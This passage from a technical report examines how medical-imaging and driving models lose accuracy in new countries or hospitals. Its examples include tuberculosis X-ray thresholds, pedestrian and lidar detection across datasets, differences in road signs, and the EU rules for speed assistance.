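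Several companies sell software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It gives each image a score, and the health programme chooses the threshold score above which a patient should have a sputum test. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software for people aged 15 and over, but in *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds* (2021) it tells each programme to calibrate the threshold to its own setting, purpose and budget.

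One reason is that the score is not a probability. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same as 30 from another. It published preliminary figures for two versions of the product CAD4TB:

| Threshold | Version 6: cases caught | Version 6: sputum tests avoided | Version 7: cases caught | Version 7: sputum tests avoided |
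|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 is the better product, but a programme that kept its threshold at 50 after installing the update would have gone from missing 3% of cases to 10%.

A model's performance also depends on whether it is used in clinics or in community screening. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives a typical prevalence of 10% to 20% among people who come to a clinic with symptoms and under 5% in community screening, where the disease also tends to be at an earlier stage and harder to see. At the same threshold, a model would catch a smaller share of cases in the community, and a larger share of its alarms would be false.

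Researchers ran five tuberculosis-detection products on the X-rays of 3,927 adults who had come to clinics with a cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam, and compared the scores with sputum tests. For CAD4TB, they chose the threshold, 36.31, that caught 90% of cases in the seven countries combined. At that threshold, sensitivity in individual countries ranged from 80% to 95.5%, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa, with 93.3% sensitivity and 71.6% specificity, met WHO's minimums of 90% and 70%.

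The researchers then set a threshold for each country that would catch 90% of its cases. This raised specificity to between 77% and 81% in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar. Tanzania had the lowest sensitivity, 80%, and needed a lower threshold. Its specificity fell to 47.6%, so more than half of people without tuberculosis would have needed a sputum test. A local threshold lets a country choose between missed cases and extra tests, but it doesn't make the software better at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without it. Changing the software would have helped Tanzania more, since another product, qXR, reached 64% specificity there.

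Equipment explains only part of this variation. Uganda scanned X-ray film into a computer until late 2022, and WHO says it does not know whether its recommendation applies to film. But in Tanzania, three-quarters of the patients with a positive sputum test had low levels of bacteria, and such patients often have less visible disease. People with HIV are also harder to diagnose from an X-ray. At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity among them was 46%. Old scars cause false alarms in people who have had tuberculosis. A threshold set for a whole country averages over these groups and has to be reset if the mix of patients changes.

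### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue, which laboratories usually stain with purple and pink dyes. The thickness of the slice, the batch of dye, the staining time and the scanner all affect the colours.

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues (2021) turned it into a benchmark for detecting whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. They trained a network on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose between versions, and tested on the fifth, whose slides looked the most different. The network correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% from the fifth, where guessing would give 50%. Results for the fifth hospital also varied by several points between training runs that differed only in their random starting values. A developer who looked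 only at results from the training hospitals could not have known which run would do best at the fifth.

All five hospitals are in one country, so accuracy can drop this much without crossing a border. Later researchers raised accuracy at the fifth hospital to about 90% by randomly varying the stain colours during training. This suggests that colour differences caused most of the loss, although the hospitals' patients and tumours may also differ.

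### Separating equipment from population

When a model performs worse in another country, the patients and the equipment have usually both changed, and the remedy depends on which change caused the drop. A new threshold or different image processing may correct for a change in equipment, but a difference in the disease itself may require retraining on local patients. Engineers face the same question with vehicle cameras. Three checks help to answer it, each by holding either the patients or the equipment constant.

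A phantom is a test object with known contents that a technician scans in place of a patient. Mackenzie and colleagues compared two images of the same breast phantom, taken five months apart on the same Fujifilm machine with nearly the same X-ray settings. The software had changed in between, and the second image had visibly more contrast. No patient was involved, so a difference in population can't be the cause. But a phantom is only a rough copy of a breast, and processing software may treat real tissue differently. Phantoms of the same type also vary in construction, so the same one has to be used each time. Comparing phantom images can show that the images differ, but not whether a model will miss more cancers.

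Paired scans answer that question better. If a model scores images of the same patients from two machines differently, the machines are almost certainly the reason, apart from small changes in position. Paired retinal photographs are easy to take. Researchers can also scan one glass slide on two scanners to isolate the effect of the scanner, stain neighbouring slices in two laboratories to isolate the effect of the stain, or split a blood sample between two tests. Repeating an X-ray exposes people to extra radiation, which is hard to justify for healthy women. Centres could instead run the unprocessed image through both versions of the image-processing software, but they would have to start storing those images first.

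Breaking results down by device requires no extra examinations. Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, and Philips images still scored about ten points lower than the others. Schurz and colleagues found that the women at their sites were similar, which also suggests that the machines caused the difference. The Scottish upgrades provided stronger evidence than either study because the same machines served the same region before and after, the jump followed the upgrade at each of four machines even though the upgrade dates differed, and the human readers acted as a control.

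Results for individual devices are weak because they include few cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that showing equal performance to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, and few devices reach that number in a year. Scores for healthy people accumulate much faster, so a screening service can notice within weeks that one machine's scores have shifted. However, the scores alone don't show whether the model has also become worse at finding cancer.

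The most useful test of a model from abroad is to compare its performance on machines of the same make and software version as those in the source country with its performance on the target country's other machines. If the model performs well on the matching machines and badly on the rest, the equipment is the likely cause. If it performs badly on all of them, differences in patients or local practice are the more likely cause. A country with no matching machines can't make this comparison and has to rely on phantoms and paired scans.

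## Pedestrian and vehicle detection in a new country

As with X-rays, it can be hard to tell why a detector misses more people abroad than at home. Researchers can study this more easily on roads than in hospitals because several teams have published large collections of labelled street images, so anyone can train a detector on one and test it on another.

### From an image to a miss rate

Many detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages. A neural network turns the image into a grid of features and lays thousands of candidate boxes over it, in sizes and shapes that the developers chose to suit their training data. One part of the network discards boxes that seem to hold only background. Another part gives each remaining box a confidence score and adjusts its edges. Single-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the selection step and score the boxes directly.

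Both kinds of detector usually finish by removing duplicate boxes. If two boxes overlap by more than a set amount, the detector keeps only the one with the higher score. In a crowd, this can delete the box around a person who stands partly behind another, so a detector may miss more people in a busy city than in a quiet one. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) filmed streets in 31 cities in 12 European countries for *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*. They counted an average of 9.5 pedestrians per image in Lyon and 1.8 in Leipzig, probably because it was raining in Leipzig.

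To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A detection counts as correct if the area that the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. Two rates follow:

miss rate = missed pedestrians ÷ all pedestrians

false alarms per image = false detections ÷ number of images

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the first rate and raises the second. Researchers therefore read off the miss rate at nine false-alarm rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one per hundred images to one per image. The log-average miss rate combines the nine values m₁ to m₉:

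log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

If the nine miss rates are 40%, 34%, 28%, 24%, 20%, 17%, 14%, 12% and 10%, the result is 20%. A lower figure is better.

The miss rate depends on which pedestrians are counted. Most studies report a "reasonable" subset that leaves out small and heavily hidden people, but they define it differently. On a mostly German collection, Braun and colleagues measured 17.2% with their own definition and 12.2% with the one the collection's creators used. Miss rates are therefore comparable only within a study. They also don't show how a detector would perform in a working car, because they average over a range of thresholds and a car uses only one. At the upper end of that range, a camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce 30 false alarms a second.

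### A British crossing and a mostly Ukrainian data set

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) asked whether JAAD, an open dataset that AMLAS also uses as an example, would be good enough for a pedestrian detector at British crossings. They imagined a self-driving car that travels on UK roads in daylight and changing weather, and must stop if somebody is on the crossing. For simplicity, they assumed that people cross the road nowhere else.

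They calculate that the car, travelling at 60 km/h, must recognise pedestrians from 50 metres away to stop comfortably. Steady braking at the rate they assume would take only 25 metres, so this distance leaves some margin. The detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five and must locate each person to within 50 cm. They use these criteria to derive 14 requirements for the data, five of which concern relevance.

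| Requirement | What Gauerhof and colleagues found in JAAD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4: images show a road as seen from a vehicle | Video from cameras behind the windscreen | Judged only together with RQ5 |
| RQ5: crossings are of a type found in the UK | No UK locations and no Pelican crossings | Fails |
| RQ6: pedestrians are of a type that may use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no range of skin colours, and nobody with an umbrella or waterproof | Fails |
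| RQ7: image format matches the car's camera | Compatible resolution | Passes |
| RQ8: camera position matches the car's | Below the rear-view mirror instead of above it | Passes |

Pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic, are common in Britain. As worded, RQ5 excludes foreign types of crossing from the data but does not require the data to include pelican crossings. A missing type of crossing is a gap in completeness, like the missing British road signs in the example by Paterson and colleagues.

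The verdict on RQ7 looks generous, because Gauerhof and colleagues check only the resolution, although they justify the requirement by noting that lenses can differ in distortion, colour fringes and how dark the corners of the image are. They later remark that JAAD's makers used consumer video cameras, not the kind of sensor normally fitted to self-driving cars. A network can depend on much subtler features of an image than its size, as in the mammography example.

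Gauerhof and colleagues may also have judged the dataset's weather coverage too strictly. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, mention hooded jackets and umbrellas when they explain why they filmed in rain and snow, so the dataset may contain a few. They also report some clips at sunset and sunrise, which Gauerhof and colleagues list as missing.

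JAAD is narrower geographically than "North America and Eastern Europe", the description in the audit, suggests. Of the clips that Kotseruba and colleagues list by location, 287 come from Kremenchuk, a city in Ukraine, and 55 from North York in Canada. Hamburg, New York and Lviv supplied 15 between them. (The list adds up to 357 clips, although the text gives 346.)

The audit also overstates the size of the collection. It says that each video yields about 82,000 images, but the clips last 5 to 15 seconds, and 82,000 frames at 30 a second would last 45 minutes. That number is the total for all the videos. *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), which uses the same collection, counts 82,032 annotated frames. The 25 videos that Gauerhof and colleagues identified as showing designated and signalised crossings therefore hold roughly 6,000 frames, not the two million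 that the audit's figure implies, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

JAAD also fails the requirement on distance, because most of its pedestrians are close to the car. A car has to decide whether to brake while people are still far away, and the detector was worse at detecting small figures, which are mostly distant. Its log-average miss rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8% for unobstructed people between 100 and 200 pixels.

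These results come from JAAD's own images. Nobody ran the detector on British streets, so the 29% doesn't include any loss of performance from the change of country. A British test might give a higher figure, and Gauerhof and colleagues say they would have to collect and label new images to find out.

Many of their requirements ask for a "sufficient range" of conditions without a number. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, show how to derive numbers for a system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway. They start with a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The system's estimate of the car's position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row. From this they derive that the detector must find more than 91% of lane markings and that more than 99.5% of its detections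 must be correct. A narrower lane leaves less room to drift, so a developer would have to repeat the calculation for a country with narrower lanes.

### Testing a detector on another collection

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) trained detectors on one collection and counted their misses on another, which the British audit could not do. The Caltech collection is ten hours of video from Los Angeles, and CityPersons comes from 27 cities, nearly all of them German. The table gives log-average miss rates for three of the detectors.

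| Detector | Los Angeles images, trained there | Los Angeles images, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons images, trained there | CityPersons images, trained in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general-purpose) | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| CSP (designed for pedestrians) | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
| BGCNet (designed for pedestrians) | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |

Every detector did worse in the other country, but the loss was far larger for detectors trained in Los Angeles and tested in Germany than for the reverse. Differences in how German and American streets look are unlikely to be the main cause, because they should also have made the move to Los Angeles hard. Hasan and colleagues instead blame the Los Angeles training data, which has 0.32 people per image against 6.47 in CityPersons, and 1,273 different people against 19,238. Detectors trained on it rarely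 see crowds, so they do badly on crowded streets.

The two specialised detectors performed best where they were trained, but the general-purpose one performed best in every test elsewhere. Hasan and colleagues suspect that pedestrian researchers adjust details such as the preset box shapes until they fit a popular test collection. They checked this by comparing plain and tailored versions of one older network. When both were trained and tested in Los Angeles, the tailored version's miss rate was 3.5 points lower. When both were trained on CityPersons and tested in Los Angeles, it was 3.5 points higher. The tailored version still did better when both were trained in Los Angeles and tested on CityPersons, so tailoring does not always harm transfer. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), an extension of the study, again found that general-purpose detectors usually transfer better.

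Local training data is not always the best choice. On the Caltech dataset, filmed in Los Angeles, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 3.2% after training on 90,000 street and surveillance images from elsewhere, compared with 6.2% after training on local images. The local training set is small and sparse, so it was easy to outperform. On CityPersons, training on the larger EuroCity Persons collection gave a miss rate of 10.9%, much the same as local training, but ten of that collection's 31 cities are in Germany, where most of CityPersons was filmed.

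Braun and colleagues isolated the effect of place more carefully. They compared seven cities in Germany and Switzerland with five farther east (Bratislava, Budapest, Ljubljana, Prague and Zagreb). They matched the two sets by season, weather, time of day and density of pedestrians, used the same number of pedestrians for training, and repeated the experiment with 20 different divisions of the images. For comparison, the table includes the effect of moving a detector between day and night.

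| Trained on | Tested on | Miss rate | Miss rate if trained on the tested condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | East | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| East | West | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Day | Night | 33.4% | 18.6% |
| Night | Day | 21.3% | 14.5% |

The regional effect was statistically significant but only about two points, while a detector trained on daytime images did about fifteen points worse at night. An assessor choosing between asking for more local images and more night images could use this comparison, at least for neighbouring European countries.

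Differences between data sets can be much larger than both effects. When Braun and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI, which was collected in Karlsruhe, and tested it on CityPersons, the miss rate was 57.7%, compared with 17.2% for a detector trained on CityPersons. Both collections are German, but KITTI has fewer pedestrians and lower-resolution images, and its labellers drew boxes tightly around each person, while CityPersons uses boxes with a fixed aspect ratio. A developer who found such a gap between KITTI and an American collection might easily have attributed it to the change of country.

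All the driving data in these tests comes from Europe and the United States, so the small regional effect is weak evidence about Indian or Nigerian cities, where the vehicles, clothing and street layout differ from Stuttgart's far more than Prague's do. The detectors are also several years old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey, reports that detectors still lose substantial accuracy across countries, partly because object size, sensors and layout differ, and that adverse conditions widen the gap.

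### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

A self-driving car must locate objects in space as well as in the image. Many do this with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, and with detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each object.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a car detector on KITTI, a German dataset, and tested it on data that Waymo, an American self-driving company, had collected in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, the detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9, and one trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3.

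The test counted a car as found only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of their combined volume. Wang and colleagues repeated it on KITTI with lower thresholds, using detectors trained on the other datasets. At thresholds of 40% and below, those detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they had found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes.

The main reason was the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup about five metres long, while the best-selling car in Germany was a four-metre hatchback. Suppose a detector trained in Germany predicts a box 4.0 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high for an American car that measures 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.7. Each dimension is at most a fifth too small, but even a perfectly placed box covers only 59% of the car's volume, which is too little for the test to count the car as detected.

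Lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from its training data. The same points on a rear bumper can belong to a short car in Karlsruhe and a long one in Phoenix. This is concept shift, because similar inputs have different correct answers.

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections, in both directions.

| Method | Germany to US (Waymo) | US (Waymo) to Germany |
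|---|---|---|
| Detector used unchanged | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to every predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Detector trained further on home scenes with resized cars | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Detector trained further on 10 labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Detector trained on local data | 85.3 | 82.5 |

Adding the size difference to the detector's predicted boxes did little or made things worse, because the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the cars it sees, so the correction overshoots. Resizing the cars in the home data worked much better. The team stretched or shrank each car, along with its laser points, by the average difference between the countries, then continued training the detector on the altered scenes. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy without any labelled local scenes. The averages could come from sales figures or a vehicle registration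 office.

Some of the remaining loss has causes other than the country. A detector trained on Lyft's data from Palo Alto scored 64.7 on the Waymo data, and one trained on data from Miami and Pittsburgh scored 40.2, though all the data came from the United States. The companies used different lidar models, and *GBlobs* (2025) explains that each lidar configuration samples a scene in its own pattern, which biases a detector towards the data it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested only cars, so their size correction may do less for pedestrians.

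*CornerPoint3D* (2025) reports that detectors still tend to predict the object sizes in their training data, even where objects are a different size. Its method locates a car's nearest corner instead of its centre, because the sensor can detect the corner, while finding the centre requires guessing the car's length.

A change of sensor alone can harm pedestrian detection more than car detection. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) tested four detectors trained on car-mounted lidar on data from a lidar fitted to a bicycle. Each detector scored between 27.5 and 40.6 points higher on vehicles than on the worse of the two classes of vulnerable road user. Poles and bushes looked like standing people in the low sensor's data. An average over all objects would hide the gap between classes, so a test abroad should report pedestrian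 results separately.

### How people cross the road

A car must also predict whether a pedestrian will step out, even if its detector finds everybody. The British case avoided this prediction by treating anyone within a metre of the crossing as about to cross, which may make the car stop unnecessarily.

*Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) compared crossing behaviour in 233 countries and territories using 4,122 hours of dashcam video from YouTube. A detector and a tracker followed pedestrians to measure their walking speed and the time between the moment they appeared to intend to cross and their first step. Pedestrians waited 3.18 seconds on average and walked at 1.20 metres a second. The longest average wait was in Qatar (6.44 seconds), and the fastest walkers were in China (1.69 metres a second).

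At the worldwide average speed, crossing a seven-metre road takes 5.8 seconds, and at the Chinese speed 4.1. This changes which gaps in the traffic a person will use. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) cites a formula for the shortest acceptable gap, in which L is the length of the crossing, S the walking speed and F a safety margin in seconds:

shortest acceptable gap = L/S + F

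With a three-second margin, the slower walker needs a gap of 8.8 seconds and the faster one 7.1, so only the faster one would cross in an eight-second gap. A model trained on the slower walkers would predict that the faster one stays on the kerb.

The national figures are rough, however. Alam and colleagues converted pixels to metres using each country's average height, which makes children seem farther away and faster than they are. They also discarded speeds below 0.5 metres a second, which removes some people who have difficulty walking. The detector that found the pedestrians may also work better in some countries than in others. Walking speed correlates only weakly with national rates of traffic deaths (about 0.18) and income inequality (about −0.19). The average wait was almost identical in Bangladesh (3.42 seconds) and the Netherlands (3.40 seconds), although their roads have little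 in common.

A larger follow-up by Alam, Martens and colleagues, *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 4965 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube*, uses 12,260 hours of video from 238 countries and territories. It again finds significant differences in pedestrian behaviour, linked to wealth, inequality, traffic deaths and other factors.

Direct comparisons of two countries find both differences and similarities. In the German and Japanese study, waits of under 12 seconds were more common among the Germans and longer waits among the Japanese. But in both countries, the more gaps people had let pass, the smaller the gaps they accepted. A model might therefore keep its general form but need new values for some parameters. *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings* (2018) found no significant difference in walking speed between crossings in Strasbourg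 and Nagoya.

The type of crossing can matter as much as the country. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), a review, reports average pedestrian speeds of 1.49 metres a second on zebra crossings and 1.74 on Pelican crossings. It also notes that traffic culture varies between cities and between town and countryside. A developer who adds the country as an input to a prediction model may therefore average over larger differences within that country, much as an "Asian" term in a heart-risk model averages over differences between Filipinos and Koreans.

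Dashcam measurements of waiting times don't show whether drivers gave way. A long wait may mean that pedestrians are cautious or that drivers rarely stop. The difference matters to designers of self-driving cars because pedestrians used to drivers not stopping may stay on the kerb even when the car has stopped for them.

Pedestrian behaviour also changes what the detector has to find. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) reports that people in Chinese cities very often cross away from marked crossings, which has caused many accidents. Vehicles there are often travelling fast when they meet these pedestrians, so the detector must find them from farther away, when they are only about 30 to 80 pixels tall in the image. The detector trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 47% at heights within that range. A safety case that kept the British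 assumption that people cross only at crossings would also exclude many of these pedestrians.

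## Road signs, signals and markings

Pedestrians look much the same in any country, but the meaning of a road sign depends on local law. A car can therefore detect every sign, signal and marking on a foreign road and still break the rules because it misinterprets them.

### Two families of signs

Most European countries, and many elsewhere, follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, which relies on shapes and symbols instead of words so that drivers can read signs abroad. A red-bordered triangle usually warns of a danger, and a red circle containing a number sets a speed limit. The United States follows its own Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which uses more words. Its warning signs are yellow diamonds, and its speed limits are white rectangles with the words "SPEED LIMIT" above the number.

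Countries within each family also differ. Warning triangles have a yellow background in Poland and Sweden but a white one in Germany and France. Ireland and Australia use yellow diamonds for warnings but red circles for speed limits. Canada's rectangular speed signs resemble the American ones but give the limit in km/h. Even within the United States, the MUTCD defines hundreds of regulatory signs with many variants, and local authorities modify them further (*SignRAG*, 2025).

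### Signals, lane markings and driving side

American traffic lights usually hang on the far side of a junction, while in much of continental Europe they stand at the stop line. A system that learned in Germany to stop just before the light would stop on the wrong side of an American junction. Many Japanese signals are horizontal with red on the right, whereas horizontal signals in Texas have red on the left. A network that relied more on the position of the lit lamp than on its colour could confuse red with green. In Austria, a flashing green light means that the green phase is about to end, but in Ontario it means that oncoming traffic has a red light and drivers may turn left.

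On American roads, yellow lines separate traffic in opposite directions and white lines separate lanes going the same way. Most European countries use white for both. A driving model trained only on American roads might therefore mistake the oncoming lane of a German country road for a second lane in its own direction. In Britain, double yellow lines run along the kerb and forbid waiting. Red surfacing marks cycle lanes in the Netherlands and many bus lanes in London.

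In countries that drive on the left, such as Britain, India and Japan, oncoming traffic appears on the right of the image and most roadside signs on the left. Developers can mirror images from countries that drive on the right to imitate this, but mirroring also reverses text and turns a "keep right" arrow into a "keep left" arrow.

Differences in units cause a simpler error. A red circle with "50" means 50 mph (80 km/h) in Britain and 50 km/h in France. A car that read a French 80 sign as miles per hour would treat speeds up to 129 km/h as legal.

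### Three kinds of failure

These differences cause three kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Do more local images help? | What else can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the symbol | Japan's stop sign, a red triangle pointing down, shown to a European model | Yes | A database of official sign designs |
| The model knows the symbol, but it has another meaning | A red circle with "50" in Britain and France | Only if the model also knows the country | A table of meanings for each country |
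| No sign or marking shows the rule | Turning right at a red light | No | A rule base or a map |

An unfamiliar symbol is one that is missing from the training data, as pelican crossings are missing from JAAD. A model trained in Europe may mistake the Japanese stop sign for the "give way" triangle, the most similar sign in its training data. Training it on enough labelled images of the Japanese sign would fix this.

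A sign that means different things in different countries is a case of concept shift. If developers train one model on British and French images and label every speed sign in km/h, identical "50" signs will have different correct labels, because British limits are in mph. The system therefore needs the country as an input, which satellite positioning can provide. It is then simpler to train the network to read "50" everywhere and have the software look up the unit in a table than to collect thousands of images to teach the network the unit.

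A photograph of a junction doesn't show a rule that has no sign. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right after stopping at a red light unless a sign forbids it. In Germany, a driver may do so only where there is a green arrow. A self-driving car might learn the local rule from recordings of local drivers, but it would also learn their bad habits, and its developer would find it harder to check what it had learned than to check a written list of rules.

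### Sign recognition in countries left out of training

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images from around the world, including altered copies, and sorted them into 454 categories. To test transfer, for each of ten public collections, they fine-tuned the models only on images from other regions, then tested them on that collection.

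The table compares two of their 19 models. ResNet50 is a standard image classifier. CLIP is a vision-language model first trained to match images with captions. It identifies a sign by comparing the image with the name of each category.

| Test collection | Categories in the collection | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 62 | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Germany | 43 | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Russia | 106 | 93.1% | 94.5% |
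| China | 127 | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| Iran | 43 | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| United States | 175 | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| Turkey | 91 | 90.2% | 97.7% |
| Slovenia | 200 | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Poland | 92 | 84.6% | 97.2% |
| Mapillary (worldwide) | 313 | 85.0% | 90.6% |

CLIP did best on nine of the ten collections. In Poland it misread 2.8% of signs, compared with 15.4% for ResNet50. However, Polish signs were excluded only from fine-tuning. CLIP's original training used a huge number of internet images, which may well have included Polish streets, so the result does not prove that CLIP could read Polish signs without having seen one.

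The figures also don't rank countries by how unusual their signs are, because the number of sign categories varies. The German collection has 43 and the Slovenian one 200, and it is easier to choose correctly among fewer. Zhao and colleagues also did not publish the score of a model trained on local images for each country, so the loss from leaving a country out is uncertain. ResNet50 scored 92.6% and CLIP 95.3% on ordinary test images from the whole data set, and they averaged 89.0% and 93.5% across the ten transfer tests. This suggests a modest loss, but the two sets of images differ.

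The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset was the hardest test for CLIP. It covers many countries, so Zhao and colleagues could not remove its region from the training data and removed only the dataset. The result therefore measures the effect of changing datasets, not countries. Zhao and colleagues also list inconsistent labels and too few images of some signs among the dataset's weaknesses, and these could lower the scores too.

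All these tests used images already cropped to the sign, so they don't show how many signs a car would fail to detect. They also cover only recognition. Zhao and colleagues merged signs with equivalent meanings into one category and did not test whether a model could identify what a driver must do. An earlier benchmark they describe kept only 46 categories that its regions shared, leaving out many local signs.

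The vision-language models did badly without fine-tuning on signs. CLIP identified 6.6% of signs from category names alone, and 9.7% when the researchers added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule. BLIP and LLaVA reached 17.5% and 17.2% with the descriptions. All three models date from 2021 to 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Adding rules as text can also lower a model's accuracy. CLIP scored 95.5% after fine-tuning on category names, but 67.4% when the researchers added scene and rule descriptions at test time. When they had included the descriptions in fine-tuning, it scored 95.8%. A developer giving a model a new country's rules as text should therefore test it with that text, because a model that has not learned to use it may get worse.

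Other researchers have replaced training on each sign with a database search. *SignRAG* describes a system that stores reference designs, finds those most similar to the sign in the image, and has a language model choose between them. *V3LMA* (2025) proposes a similar comparison with a database of one country's signs and their descriptions, which are available on Wikipedia, and also shows each design at the angles from which a driver would see it. In principle, a developer could add a country by loading its official designs and meanings. This would address unknown symbols and symbols whose meaning differs there, but not rules that have no sign.

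### The EU rule on speed assistance

European Union law has had to deal with differences in speed signs between member states. New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to keep the car within it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements. Its second annex lists each member state's speed signs and the limit the system should derive from each one, separately for cars, vans, buses and lorries.

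The table gives the expected response for a car, in km/h. The entries for Germany and Sweden show why the system needs to know the country.

| Sign | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle with "70" | 70 | 70 |
| Entry to a town | 50 | No limit implied |
| Exit from a town | 100 | No limit implied |
| Start of a motorway | No general limit | No limit implied |
| Start of a residential zone | 5 | 5 |
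| End of a posted limit | National limit for that type of road | No such sign listed |

A German town-name sign sets a speed limit of 50 km/h without showing a number, whereas in Sweden drivers entering a town must follow the numbered signs. A system that applied the Swedish rules in Germany would keep showing 100 km/h when a car entered a town from a road with that limit. A system that applied the German rules in Sweden would show 50 km/h even if the posted limit were 70 km/h. Neither system would have misread a sign, so training on more photographs of town signs would not correct the error.

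The same difficulty arises between other countries. The limit for cars leaving a town is 80 km/h in France, 90 in Poland and 100 in Austria. In Belgium the town sign means 50, but the Commission lets a system read it as 30 if the system can tell which region it is in. Lithuania's motorway sign means 130 from April to the end of October and 110 in winter. Manufacturers don't have to handle such seasonal changes, and a system that can't should assume the most common condition.

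The system must detect the country automatically or let the driver select it. A posted number takes precedence over any other information in the car. The European Commission considers a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps the most reliable design, but manufacturers may choose another. Manufacturers must keep the system reliable for at least 14 years and supply free updates for the first seven. Map updates must come at least once a year.

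The first annex describes how to test a system before approval. In one test, the system must read at least three numbered signs that are missing from its map and show each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. Another test covers at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it, or that end a limit. The main test is a 400 km drive on public roads, which may stop after 300 km if the result is stable. Urban roads, rural roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The system passes if it has the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road.

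The annex requires the drive to be a single loop on public roads within the EU but does not specify how many countries it must cover, so a manufacturer could complete it in one country. For the other member states, the manufacturer submits documents that identify difficult situations and explain how the system handles them. The testing body then judges whether the manufacturer has taken reasonable steps. AMLAS accepts similar written justifications for foreign data, but the EU also supplies a list of correct answers for each country.

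Some provisions make the test easier than ordinary driving. Signs that are missing, partly hidden or ambiguous don't count unless the manufacturer asks for them to. The manufacturer may also let a machine-learning system adapt on real roads before the test, but not on any part of the test route. The system therefore can't memorise the route, but it can still adapt to the signs of the country where it is tested.

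### Speed assistance on real roads

Scoring by distance can hide errors. Suppose a car drives 45 km on a motorway with one speed limit and 5 km through a town where the limit changes four times. If its system reads only the motorway limit correctly, it is right for 90% of the distance but at just one of the five signs. The requirement of 80% on each type of road rules out this case, but not milder ones.

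Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, measured how accurately three cars showed the speed limit, both by distance driven and at the points where the limit changed. The worst performer, an MG ZS, was correct over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. The best car was correct over 98% of the distance and at 90% of the changes, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that this is "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". Under the EU rule, drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

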